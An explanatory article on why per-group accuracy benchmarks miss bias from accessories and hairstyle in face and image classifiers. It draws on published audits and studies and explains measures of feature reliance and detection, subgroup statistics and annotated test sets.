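# Why accuracy benchmarks miss bias tied to the features a model uses

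## Labels, features and two kinds of unequal treatment

A smile classifier takes a photograph of a face and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the person is to be smiling. Suppose one classifier gives a somewhat higher score whenever the person wears glasses. Most of its answers are still right, because most faces score well away from the cutoff between smiling and not smiling, but some unsmiling people with glasses now count as smiling. If older people wear glasses more often, more of these mistakes affect them. The classifier may also fail to detect glasses on some faces, so that two people wearing the same glasses get different scores.

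Testers usually check such a model for unfairness with a fairness benchmark, a set of test photographs. Each photograph comes with a demographic group and a label, which is the answer recorded as correct ("smiling" or "not smiling"). The tester runs the model and computes its accuracy for each group, which is the share of photographs where the model's answer matches the label. The results show whether the model is right equally often for older and younger people, but they include nothing about glasses unless someone has also recorded who wears them.

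The glasses are an illustration, but researchers have measured the same fault with make-up. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, trained a smile classifier on CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They generated artificial faces and altered one characteristic at a time. Adding lipstick changed the classifier's result from "not smiling" to "smiling" for 16.3% of the faces it had scored as "not smiling", and adding heavy make-up did so for 12.4%. Adding a goatee changed 12.4% of the "smiling" results to "not smiling". The researchers looked through examples and found that the mouths stayed nearly identical.

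On real photographs, the same classifier was right for 90.0% of the women and 88.4% of the men, a gap that would alarm few auditors. Its errors differed much more: it missed 5.0% of women's smiles and 11.2% of men's, and it reported a smile on 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men. One would expect this pattern if make-up raises the smile score and beards lower it. The pattern doesn't prove that they do, because the generator did not separate the characteristics cleanly, and adding make-up sometimes also lengthened the hair or removed a beard.

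### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. In a convolutional network, a common design for image models, these numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer has many small filters, or units, and each unit produces a large number wherever a particular pattern occurs in the previous layer's output. Early units tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. The final stage weights and combines the later units' responses to produce a score, and a threshold, often 0.5, converts the score into a label.

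A feature is information that a particular model extracts from its input and can use in its output. Nobody has to specify the features in advance. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "airplane", yet one of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer had become an airplane detector. On pictures from a different collection, that unit's response alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

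Bau and colleagues switched off some of these units to find out whether the network used them. The four that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top twenty it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

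A network trained on smile labels can learn a unit for lipstick or glasses in the same way if lipstick or glasses help predict the labels in its training pictures. They may well help in celebrity photographs. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) attributes the make-up effect in another smile classifier to the occasion of the pictures, since female celebrities at public events are more likely both to wear make-up and to smile. A benchmark only compares the model's final label with the recorded one, so a model that detects smiles from the mouth can get the same score as one that detects some of them from lipstick.

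### What accuracy by group records

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the model for most later audits of this kind, and had drawn more than 3,400 citations by the count in the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that classified faces as female or male. Two existing test collections were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The members came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for their range of skin colour and high share of women in parliament.

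A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They labeled gender by the person's name, title and appearance. Combining the skin and gender labels gave four groups. The table shows the share of each group that the products misclassified in April and May 2017.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
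|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The figures in the left-hand column are hard to guess from those in the right-hand column. Splitting the data by gender alone, or by skin type alone, also understates the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

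These figures are now out of date. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the three companies' new versions in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered, and found that Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of these women and Kairos's 22.5%.

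The method is still used, although the original results are dated, and it still has the same limitation. The benchmark recorded skin type and gender but not glasses, headscarves, jewellery, make-up or hair. Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause of the errors, suggesting that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or "gender display norms" that were rare in the products' training data. One product might fail on darker-skinned women because of their skin tone and another because it treats short hair as a sign of a man, but both could produce the same row in the table.

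High overall accuracy can hide lower accuracy on faces with a particular accessory. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a gender classifier on CelebA. It was right on 98.7% of all faces but on 92.8% of those with eyeglasses.

### Reliance and detection

An attribute is a property of the person or the picture that people can name and annotate, such as glasses, a hat or hair length. An accessory is an attribute that a person wears and can take off. Features exist in the model and may not match anything an annotator would label. A unit in the model may respond to dark frames but not rimless ones, to both glasses and heavy eyebrows, or to something that has no ordinary name.

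Feature reliance is how much the model's output changes when a feature is present and everything else stays fixed. For features that match a nameable attribute, Denton and colleagues give a simple measure. Write f(x) for the score that the model gives to image x. Then

reliance = average of [ f(face with the attribute) − f(same face without it) ]

over many faces. The result is close to zero if the attribute makes no difference, positive if it raises the score and negative if it lowers it. Consider a face that scores 0.46 without glasses and 0.58 with them. The reliance is 0.12, and the label flips, because the threshold of 0.5 lies between the two scores. Another face may go from 0.80 to 0.92. The reliance is the same, but the label stays as it was, and a tester who looks only at labels would not notice anything.

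The feature detection rate is how often the model detects a feature when it is present. For glasses, it is the share of pictures of people wearing glasses in which the model's internal response to glasses is strong enough to count as "on". This rate can differ between groups even if the model treats all the glasses it detects the same way.

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a model detects a feature more often in one group or gives it more weight there. Suppose that detecting glasses adds 0.10 to a smile score, and that the model detects them on nine out of ten younger wearers but only six out of ten older ones. Putting glasses on people will then raise the average score by 0.09 in the younger group and 0.06 in the older group. A tester who sees only the scores would conclude that the model relies on glasses more for younger people, although it gives them the same weight for everyone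 and the fault is that it detects them less often on older people.

### Unfair use and unequal detection

A model has feature-specific bias if it uses a feature unfairly or detects the feature better in some groups than in others.

A model can use features unfairly while applying the same rule to everyone, if it relies on an irrelevant feature that is more common in one group. According to *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024), gender in CelebA is closely correlated with lipstick, earrings and blond hair, and classifiers pick up such attributes because they are easier to learn than the real target. The paper's example is a gender classifier that uses lipstick as a shortcut. The consequence is clearer in a smile classifier, since lipstick has no bearing on whether someone is smiling. Even if lipstick raised a man's score by exactly as much as a woman's, nearly all the false smile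 predictions it caused would be for women.

An accessory can also shift the output more in one group than in another. The clearest numbers come from face matching, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. *CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) tested several systems on pairs of artificial portraits, each pair made up of a face and an edited copy. When the edit added sunglasses, Amazon's Rekognition failed to match 24% of the pairs for East Asian men and 29% for East Asian women. In the other six groups, the failure rate was between 0% and 4%. The samples are small, at most 75 pairs per group, but chance is unlikely to explain 18 and 22 failures in the two East Asian groups when no other group had more than three.

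The cause of the difference is less certain. Sunglasses hide the eyes, so some loss is unavoidable, but that applies to every group. Two open-source systems, AdaFace and MagFace, also did worst on East Asian faces with sunglasses. Either the weakness is widespread or the editing software drew heavier sunglasses on those faces. The evidence on smile scores is thinner. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* reports that moderate make-up moved the classifier from uncertain to a confident "smile" on one face and had the opposite effect on another. It raises the possibility that the effect depends on skin colour, but a handful of images is too few to establish this.

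*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an example of unequal detection. It describes a glasses detector built to respond to glasses mainly when the wearer is older, so a younger person in ordinary glasses gets a weaker response solely because of age. A second detector was built to respond more strongly to glasses on younger wearers. Both were used to test a method for finding such dependencies. They illustrate the fault but don't show how common it is in models that haven't been deliberately altered.

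### When a model may use an accessory

A glasses detector should rely on glasses as much as possible, while a smile classifier should not rely on them at all, because the two labels mean different things. Denton and colleagues apply the same distinction to changes in a classifier's score. They expect the score to change when the altered attribute is relevant to the task, as the shape of the mouth is to smiling, and treat a change as suspect when the attribute is irrelevant, as hair colour is. Someone has to decide which attributes are relevant, and they cannot do so from the data, because lipstick predicts smiles there despite being irrelevant to smiling.

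Some cases are hard to judge. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) found that a smile classifier responded to high cheekbones, and that red make-up on the cheeks made it even more confident. The paper treats the cheekbones as a spurious correlation. Denton and colleagues had set aside their own cheekbone result because the generated faces' mouths changed along with their cheeks, so the test showed nothing about bias. Both positions are reasonable. A smile lifts the cheeks, and a model may fairly use that, but some people have high cheekbones when they are not smiling. The red make-up is easier to judge because it doesn't change the expression.

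A gender classifier's use of lipstick is harder to judge because it depends on what the label records. If the label records how a person presents to others, lipstick is weak but relevant evidence. If it is supposed to record the person's gender, lipstick is a shortcut that will fail for women who don't wear it and men who do.

A model can be unfair in how it detects an accessory even when it is allowed to use that accessory. For example, a glasses detector should look for glasses, but it is unfair to older people if it misses their glasses more often than other people's. An ordinary benchmark with glasses labels and age groups would show this gap, because the label is the accessory itself. A smile classifier's label concerns the mouth, so an equally large gap in detecting glasses can leave its accuracy for each group unchanged.

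## How equal accuracy can hide unequal use of a feature

### Averages over wearers and non-wearers

A group's accuracy is an average over everyone in the group. In most test sets only a minority of people wear any particular accessory, so a model can do badly on the wearers without lowering the average much.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs from each of two groups, and the model makes 50 errors in each. A tester then records who is wearing glasses and counts the errors again.

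| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all 1,000 people | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy for the group | 95% | 95% |
| People wearing glasses | 50 | 40 |
| Errors among wearers | 15 | 2 |
| Accuracy for wearers | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy for non-wearers | 96.3% | 95% |

Both groups score 95%, yet the model is six times as likely to be wrong about a glasses wearer in group A as about one in group B. It does slightly better on group A's other 950 people, and an extra 1.3 points of accuracy across 950 people cancels a shortfall of 25 points across 50. In general,

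group accuracy = p × (accuracy for wearers) + (1 − p) × (accuracy for non-wearers)

where p is the share of the group that wears the accessory. When p is 5%, a fall of 20 points in the wearers' accuracy lowers the group's accuracy by a single point. All 50 of group A's errors could even fall on its 50 wearers. The model would then be wrong about every one of them, and the group would still score 95%.

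Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem in medicine. Hidden stratification means that the data contain unrecognized subsets, and a good average can conceal poor results on one of them. Their main example is a model that reads chest X-rays for signs of 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no drain. Labels added later showed that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

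The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For pneumothorax, the model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The figure for cases without a drain matters most to patients, because these cases may still be untreated, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

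A chest drain is much like an accessory because it is visible, removable and not part of the condition that the label records. Comparing treated and untreated cases doesn't prove that the model uses drains, since the cases may differ in other ways. Some hidden subsets don't involve a misleading object. For example, a hip-fracture model in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

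### Fairness gerrymandering

Differences between subgroups can also cancel when a tester compares people by one characteristic at a time. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and, independently, by gender. A classifier approves every black man and every white woman, and rejects every black woman and every white man. It therefore approves half of each race and half of each gender, so a tester who compares only races or only genders finds no difference.

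The same thing can happen with an accessory in place of race or gender. Kearns and colleagues' remedy is to test many subgroups, and they call a classifier fair within a tolerance γ if every subgroup g satisfies

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

Here α(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, and β(g) is the gap between the classifier's approval rate for the subgroup and its rate for everyone. A second version of the rule compares false positive rates. Multiplying by α keeps the test from reacting to chance results in tiny subgroups, but it also lets larger gaps pass in small groups of wearers. If β compares error rates, the glasses wearers in group A have α = 50/2,000 = 0.025 and β = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the product is about 0.006. The model would pass at a tolerance of 0.01, which is within the range of 0 to 0.029 that Kearns and colleagues tried in their experiments.

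The number of subgroups also makes testing difficult. By the paper's count, d yes-or-no attributes produce 2^d subgroups, or more than a trillion for the 40 attributes annotated in CelebA. A tester can't require equal treatment of every possible set of people either, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong.

Kearns and colleagues showed that searching for a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a simple rule predicts those decisions better than chance, it picks out a subgroup that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve this problem for every dataset, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. The researchers used linear regression to search data on 1,994 US communities with 18 attributes, mostly about race.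 *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, reports later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often equalized results for whole groups but left substantial differences between combinations of groups.

Even a perfect search would cover only the attributes the auditor has data on. In Kearns and colleagues' model, each person also has unprotected attributes, which the auditor may not see or even know about. Glasses and headscarves are among these unless someone annotates them.

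### Cues that stand in for the label

A gender benchmark might contain 500 women, 490 of whom wear lipstick, and 500 men, none of whom do. A program that only checks for lipstick would be right about 490 women and all 500 men, for a score of 99%. A classifier that examines the whole face and makes ten mistakes, all on women, would also score 99%. Both would have the same accuracy for each gender, 98% for women and 100% for men. But on women without lipstick, the lipstick detector would always be wrong, while the whole-face classifier could still be right.

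*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails when conditions change. Its example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore give the right answers: judging by shape, counting white pixels, or checking the position.

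Researchers usually split one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets, so the test pictures have the same regularities and all three rules pass. The network in the demonstration had learned the position rule, so it did very well on the ordinary test but no better than random guessing when the researchers put the shapes in other positions. Collecting more pictures from the same source would not have helped, because shape and position would still have been correlated.

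Cosmetics have caused this problem in research on predicting gender from close-up images of the iris, the colored part of the eye. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017) re-examined one dataset and found visible mascara or eyeliner in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. A network trained on images that included mascara recognized more of the women who wore cosmetics and fewer of those who didn't, so part of its apparent ability to predict gender from the iris came from make-up.

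*Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women make up 99% of the people wearing lipstick in CelebA and 96% of those wearing earrings, but only 21% of those wearing eyeglasses. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.789 between the lipstick and "male" labels. If each label applied to half the pictures, a classifier that used only lipstick would get about 89% of genders right. The gender classifier that Aslam and colleagues trained was right on nearly 99% of CelebA, so it must use more than lipstick. It could still rely on lipstick when a face is otherwise ambiguous, and its accuracy would not show this.

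An experiment from the Stanford AI Lab shows that using a feature may barely change a model's benchmark score. Researchers trained small networks to judge whether people in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick. One network received the photograph and an extra input stating whether the person wore earrings, while the other received only the photograph. The first scored 82% and the second about one point less. When the researchers reversed the earrings input, the first network's accuracy fell by about 17 points. Before the reversal, it was right for over 85% of people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, but for only 33% of those who wore earrings without lipstick. The extra input made earrings unusually easy to use, so a network that has to find them in the picture may rely on them less.

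A model may not use a cue even when the cue correlates strongly with the label. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* tested a gender classifier trained on FairFace, another collection of face photographs. Adding make-up to one face barely changed the result, and when the researchers also shortened the hair, the hair had a much larger effect. They edited only two photographs, but that is enough to show that a tester can't use correlations in the data to determine which features a model relies on.

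### Scores that change while the label stays the same

An accessory or make-up can also change a classifier's score without changing the label. In a small test in *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers ran a gender classifier on a few pictures of people with and without eye make-up. Its confidence in "male" was lower for every man when he wore make-up, but only some of the labels changed. A benchmark would have counted the unchanged labels as correct both times.

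These smaller changes matter when users rank people by score. Suppose an employer scores applicants' videos for friendliness and interviews the top ten. Two applicants would both score 0.90, but one wears glasses, which lowers that applicant's score to 0.85. Both still get the label "friendly" if the threshold is 0.5. But if the tenth-highest score is 0.88, only the applicant without glasses gets an interview.

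Comparing each group's average score doesn't solve this. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) examines the usual measures of demographic parity, the requirement that a model's predictions be independent of group membership. These measures compare the groups' average scores, or the share of each group above one threshold, and both can show no difference even when the scores are distributed quite differently. For example, half of one group might score 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of another scores 0.6 and half 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, and half of each is above a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, however, half of the first group passes and nobody in the second does.

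### More statistics from the same data

A tester could report every measure an ordinary benchmark allows, including each group's false positives, false negatives and full distribution of scores. This would catch more problems, such as the uneven errors of Denton and colleagues' smile classifier.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved that such statistics have a limit. They call a test oblivious if it uses only the true outcome, the person's group and the model's output. All the statistics above are oblivious. Hardt and colleagues then describe two lenders whose scores predict whether people will repay a loan:

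- The first lender adds together a measure of financial activity and a feature that merely reveals the applicant's group, such as the languages spoken at home. In the simplest version the score is A + X, where A is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and X is the true outcome (also +1 or −1) plus random noise.
- The second lender uses only the applicant's income, which directly determines the chance of repayment in this case.

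Most people would judge the two scores differently because the first one profiles applicants by group. But Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that outcome, group and score occur together in the same proportions for both lenders. Every oblivious test therefore gives the same result for both, however much data the tester has.

One such pair is enough to prove that a tester can't, in general, work out which features a model uses from labels, groups and scores alone, though it doesn't mean that every unfair model will pass. The tester also needs information from another source, such as how the score changes when they change the input.

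### Formulas for reliance and detection

To compare feature reliance between groups, an auditor calculates it separately for each group g, as the effect of accessory a on the scores:

effect(a, g) = mean score with a − mean score without a, for the same people in g

The auditor then compares the groups by computing effect(a, A) − effect(a, B). If glasses raise the score by an average of 0.12 in group A and 0.02 in group B, the difference is 0.10.

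Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect in the same way and show why it must be measured on the same people. They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and varied how often each kind was red. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The average scores of red and green bars differed by 0.21, which suggested that the network used color. But when the researchers changed only the color of each bar, the effect was zero. The averages had differed because red bars were more often horizontal. When 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars were red, the network did use color, but the true effect was 0.58, while comparing averages gave 1.00.

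The same calculation works for faces, though they are harder to edit than colored bars. Goyal and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CelebA pictures chosen so that 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore eyeglasses. The classifier gave one person with glasses a score of 0.88 for "woman". After an image generator removed the glasses, the score fell to 0.40, so the effect for this face was 0.48. When they trained a classifier on pictures in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, removing the glasses from another face lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.92.

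The auditor can write the feature detection rate for each group as a probability:

detection(a, g) = P(the model registers a | a is present, group g)

This is calculated like the true positive rate that Hardt and colleagues compare between groups, but it uses the accessory instead of the label and the internal response instead of the final answer. The auditor also needs the false alarm rate, the probability that the model registers the accessory when it is absent, because without it a unit that is always on would appear to detect glasses perfectly.

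In a simple model that adds a fixed weight w to the score whenever it registers the accessory, the two measures are related by

effect = w × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Equal effects can therefore hide two differences that cancel out. Suppose the model has no false alarms and detects glasses on 90% of wearers in group A and 60% in group B. If each detection adds 0.10 to the score in group A and 0.15 in group B, wearing glasses raises the average score by 0.09 in both groups. An auditor would have to measure detection separately to find either difference. Real networks combine features in more complex ways, so the formula is only a guide to what can go wrong.

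### What attribute labels can reveal

Benchmarks can avoid the first problem, averaging. If the test set in the glasses example had recorded who wore glasses, the tester would have found the gap between 70% and 95%. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says developers should test relevant subsets separately and have the data needed to identify them.

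*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a model reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, was more likely to miss abnormalities involving architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of the tissue. This held after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, so a tester who compared only racial groups would have overlooked the main problem.

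Measuring accuracy by group and attribute requires labels for the relevant attributes and enough images of each combination for a reliable estimate. Even then, the results show where a model makes errors but not why.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that more detailed labels are limited by their designers' understanding, and that new treatments can make an existing set out of date. They also tried a method that needs no subset labels, grouping the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features and comparing the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error group, so the grouping would have pointed a radiologist to the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate the subsets usefully. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), also about medical imaging, notes that important failures do not always follow the categories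 that developers have on record.

A fixed set of labels cannot cover features that nobody thought to annotate. A benchmark with a "glasses" label would not reveal that a model responded only to dark frames. A tester who found this could add a label for dark frames, but another model trained on the same photographs might respond to the shape of the lenses or to reflections in them.

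## Photographs re-scored by accessory and hairstyle

An auditor who has labels for accessories and hairstyles can re-score the model's existing answers separately for each accessory or hairstyle, without new photographs or access to the inside of the model. However, most test sets lack either the labels or enough photographs of each one.

### What existing test sets record

For *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators recorded the hair, headwear and eyewear of 50,000 people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a set of photographs from consenting, paid participants who described most of their own attributes. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) adds only ethnicity and sex labels to an existing collection for testing face detectors. The table compares these three with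 four other datasets that researchers use to test fairness.

| Test set | Size | Demographic labels | Accessory and hair labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 images | Sex, age, seven ethnic groups | None |
| CelebA | About 202,000 images | Gender, young or not | Eyeglasses, hats, earrings, make-up, hairstyle, hair colour, beards |
| MIAP | 100,000 images, 454,000 people | Perceived gender presentation and age group | None |
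| FACET | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | Perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone | Headscarf, face mask, hat, eyewear, hair type and colour, facial hair |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26,467 videos, 5,567 people | Age, gender, disability, skin tone | Some additional attributes |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | Pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone | 15 hairstyles, 7 hair types, facial hair, headwear, make-up, clothing |
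| WIDER-FAIR | 16,256 images | Perceived ethnicity and sex | None |

FairFace labels photographs by ethnic group and CelebA labels them for glasses, but neither does both. An auditor who uses both sets still can't find out whether a model does worse on Black people with glasses than on white people with glasses. Of the image sets here, only FACET and FHIBE record both skin tone and a range of accessories.

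FACET labels headscarves because an earlier result could not be interpreted without such a label. A model had predicted the concept "hijab" more often for lighter-skinned than for darker-skinned people in UTKFace, another face collection. Gustafson and colleagues point out that the difference could be a bias or could be correct, since UTKFace doesn't record who is wearing a hijab.

The rules for choosing photographs can also remove accessories from a test set. Moussi and colleagues dropped every image containing a face that was very small, very blurred or heavily covered, or that their single annotator could not classify. This was reasonable, because hard images might be more common in one ethnic group and distort the comparison. But masks, veils and large sunglasses also cover faces, so the set may contain few of the people whose accessories interfere most with detection. A detector that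 Moussi and colleagues trained on these images found Black people's faces less often than other people's. The labels cannot be used to check whether hair or headwear contributed to this difference.

### How few photographs fall in each cell

A cell is the set of test images that share one combination of group and attribute, such as older women with glasses. Each extra label splits the images into smaller sets. Sorting FHIBE by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone alone gives 1,234 groups. The largest has 1,129 images, the smallest has one, and the median is 9. If a model is right on 8 of 9 images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 56% to 98%, so the model could be poor or excellent. Sorting every group again by FHIBE's 15 hairstyles would create up to 18,510 cells for 10,318 images.

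FACET is larger and has fewer demographic categories. Xiang and colleagues count 82 groups by gender, age and skin tone, with a median of 284 images per group. About 11% of the people in FACET wear glasses or sunglasses, so a typical group might have 31 wearers. About 5% wear headscarves, which would give 14 per typical group, but headscarves are surely spread much less evenly, with most worn by women. Only 296 people in FACET have dreadlocks, an average of fewer than four per group.

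Researchers usually deal with this by ignoring small cells. When Gustafson and colleagues tested how well models recognise people's occupations, they compared two groups only if each had at least 50 examples. Xiang and colleagues required at least ten people per group. A minimum excludes the noisiest scores, but also the rare combinations that an auditor may most want to check.

Comparing many cells creates a second problem, because some will differ by chance. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Fifteen hairstyles make 105 pairs, so each difference needs a p-value below about 0.0005 to count as significant. Differences between small cells will rarely meet this threshold, even when they are real.

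### Face matching and 47 attributes

Much larger collections exist for face matching. In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021), Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues sorted 3.3 million photographs of more than 9,000 people by 47 attributes, then tested two matching models, FaceNet and ArcFace. Both models are old, though Xiang and colleagues tested them again in 2025.

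A matching model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system reports a match if two embeddings are similar enough. A stricter threshold reduces false matches between strangers but increases missed matches, where the system rejects two photographs of the same person. Terhörst and colleagues fixed the rate of false matches at 1 in 1,000 and measured the share of missed matches separately for photographs with and without a given attribute. The table gives some of the results.

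| Attribute | FaceNet, with | FaceNet, without | ArcFace, with | ArcFace, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 43.2% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Hat | 55.6% | 30.4% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Earrings | 41.9% | 33.8% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Bangs | 45.5% | 32.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Wavy hair | 41.0% | 34.2% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Necktie | 19.7% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% |

ArcFace is far more accurate than FaceNet, but both miss nearly twice as many matches when people wear hats. Both models also make more errors on photographs of people with glasses or bangs. The researchers say this is because hats, glasses and bangs hide part of the face, and because people change their hats and glasses from one photograph to the next.

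FaceNet misses more matches in photographs of people with wavy hair or earrings, while ArcFace misses fewer. The paper says the two models share a network design and training photographs but differ in the rule used to train them. They also crop and align faces differently, so the training rule may not fully explain the difference in results. An auditor who used only FaceNet's results to predict how these features affect ArcFace would have been wrong.

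The direction of the bias can change within one model when the threshold changes. When Terhörst and colleagues allowed only 1 false match in 10,000, ArcFace missed 10.6% of matches with earrings and 10.1% without, reversing the small advantage for earrings in the table. The reversal was larger for blond hair. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, ArcFace's error rate was 3.1% for blond people and 4.1% for others, but at the strictest threshold it missed 12.4% of matches for blond people and 10.2% for others. A vendor and an airport that use different thresholds could therefore test the same model and disagree about who it disadvantages.

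#### Random groups as a check on set size

Far fewer photographs show hats than bare heads, and the size of a set can affect its measured error rate. To check for this, Terhörst and colleagues drew random control groups for each attribute, six the size of the set with the attribute and six the size of the set without it. Because the photographs were chosen at random, any consistent difference between the two sizes must come from size itself. They accepted a result as valid if the error rates of the two kinds of control group differed by less than 10% in relative terms. For hats and FaceNet, the control groups' error rates were 31.2% and 32.5%, a relative difference of 4%.

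A comparison with random groups of the same sizes showed that most of FaceNet's apparent advantage for people with goatees came from the small number of photographs. FaceNet missed 18.8% of matches among faces with a goatee and 35.5% among the rest, while the random groups gave miss rates of 20.1% and 32.5%.

The 10% rule also discards some results that should be kept. ArcFace missed 13.0% of matches when something such as hair or a hat covered the forehead, and 6.1% when nothing did. The error rates in the control groups were 6.4% and 7.2%, a difference of 11%, so this result fails the test. But the smaller set, covered foreheads, had the lower error rate in the controls and the higher one in the real data. Set size alone would have lowered the error rate for covered foreheads, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

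#### Where the labels came from

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, labeled 3.3 million photographs with classifiers instead of by hand. They trained the classifiers on two smaller collections that already had attribute labels, one of them CelebA. Each classifier made 100 predictions per photograph, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If its confidence was low or its predictions varied too much, the researchers left the label blank. About a fifth of the labels in the finished set are blank.

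Three people then checked 50 photographs labeled as having each attribute and 50 labeled as not having it. They agreed with 90% of the eyeglasses labels and 92% of the hat labels. All the mistakes were false positives, with no eyeglasses on 20% of the faces labeled as wearing them and no hat on 16% of the faces labeled as wearing one. These mistakes mix bare faces in with the wearers, so they probably make the measured effect of glasses and hats too small. The earring labels are less reliable, with 30% of the positive ones wrong.

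A more awkward problem is that the classifiers worked from the embeddings of FaceNet, one of the two models that the later study tested, instead of from the photographs. If FaceNet failed to register glasses on some people's faces, its embeddings would contain little trace of the glasses, and the classifier would tend to leave the label blank or record "no glasses". The human check found no missed glasses among the 50 faces labeled as having none, so most such cases, if any exist, are probably among the blanks. The test would then leave out some of the faces on which FaceNet is worst at detecting glasses.

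Terhörst and colleagues did not examine accessories in combination with demographic groups, so an auditor can learn from their results that hats make matching harder, but not whether hats make it harder for women than for men.

### Hairstyle and differences between groups

Xiang and colleagues first found a difference in accuracy between groups, then looked for attributes that might explain it. They tested ArcFace, FaceNet and CurricularFace on face matching with FHIBE's photographs. All three models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her/hers".

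To look for a reason, the researchers formed all 15,474 possible pairs of photographs of the same person and about 4.9 million pairs of different people. They matched the different people by pronoun and similar skin tone, which made them harder to tell apart. They then looked for attribute values that often occurred with errors and identified hairstyle, which varied more among the "she/her/hers" participants. The main text gives no figure for how much of the gap this explains. A plausible explanation is that two photographs of the same person look less alike when she wears her hair down in one and tied back in the other.

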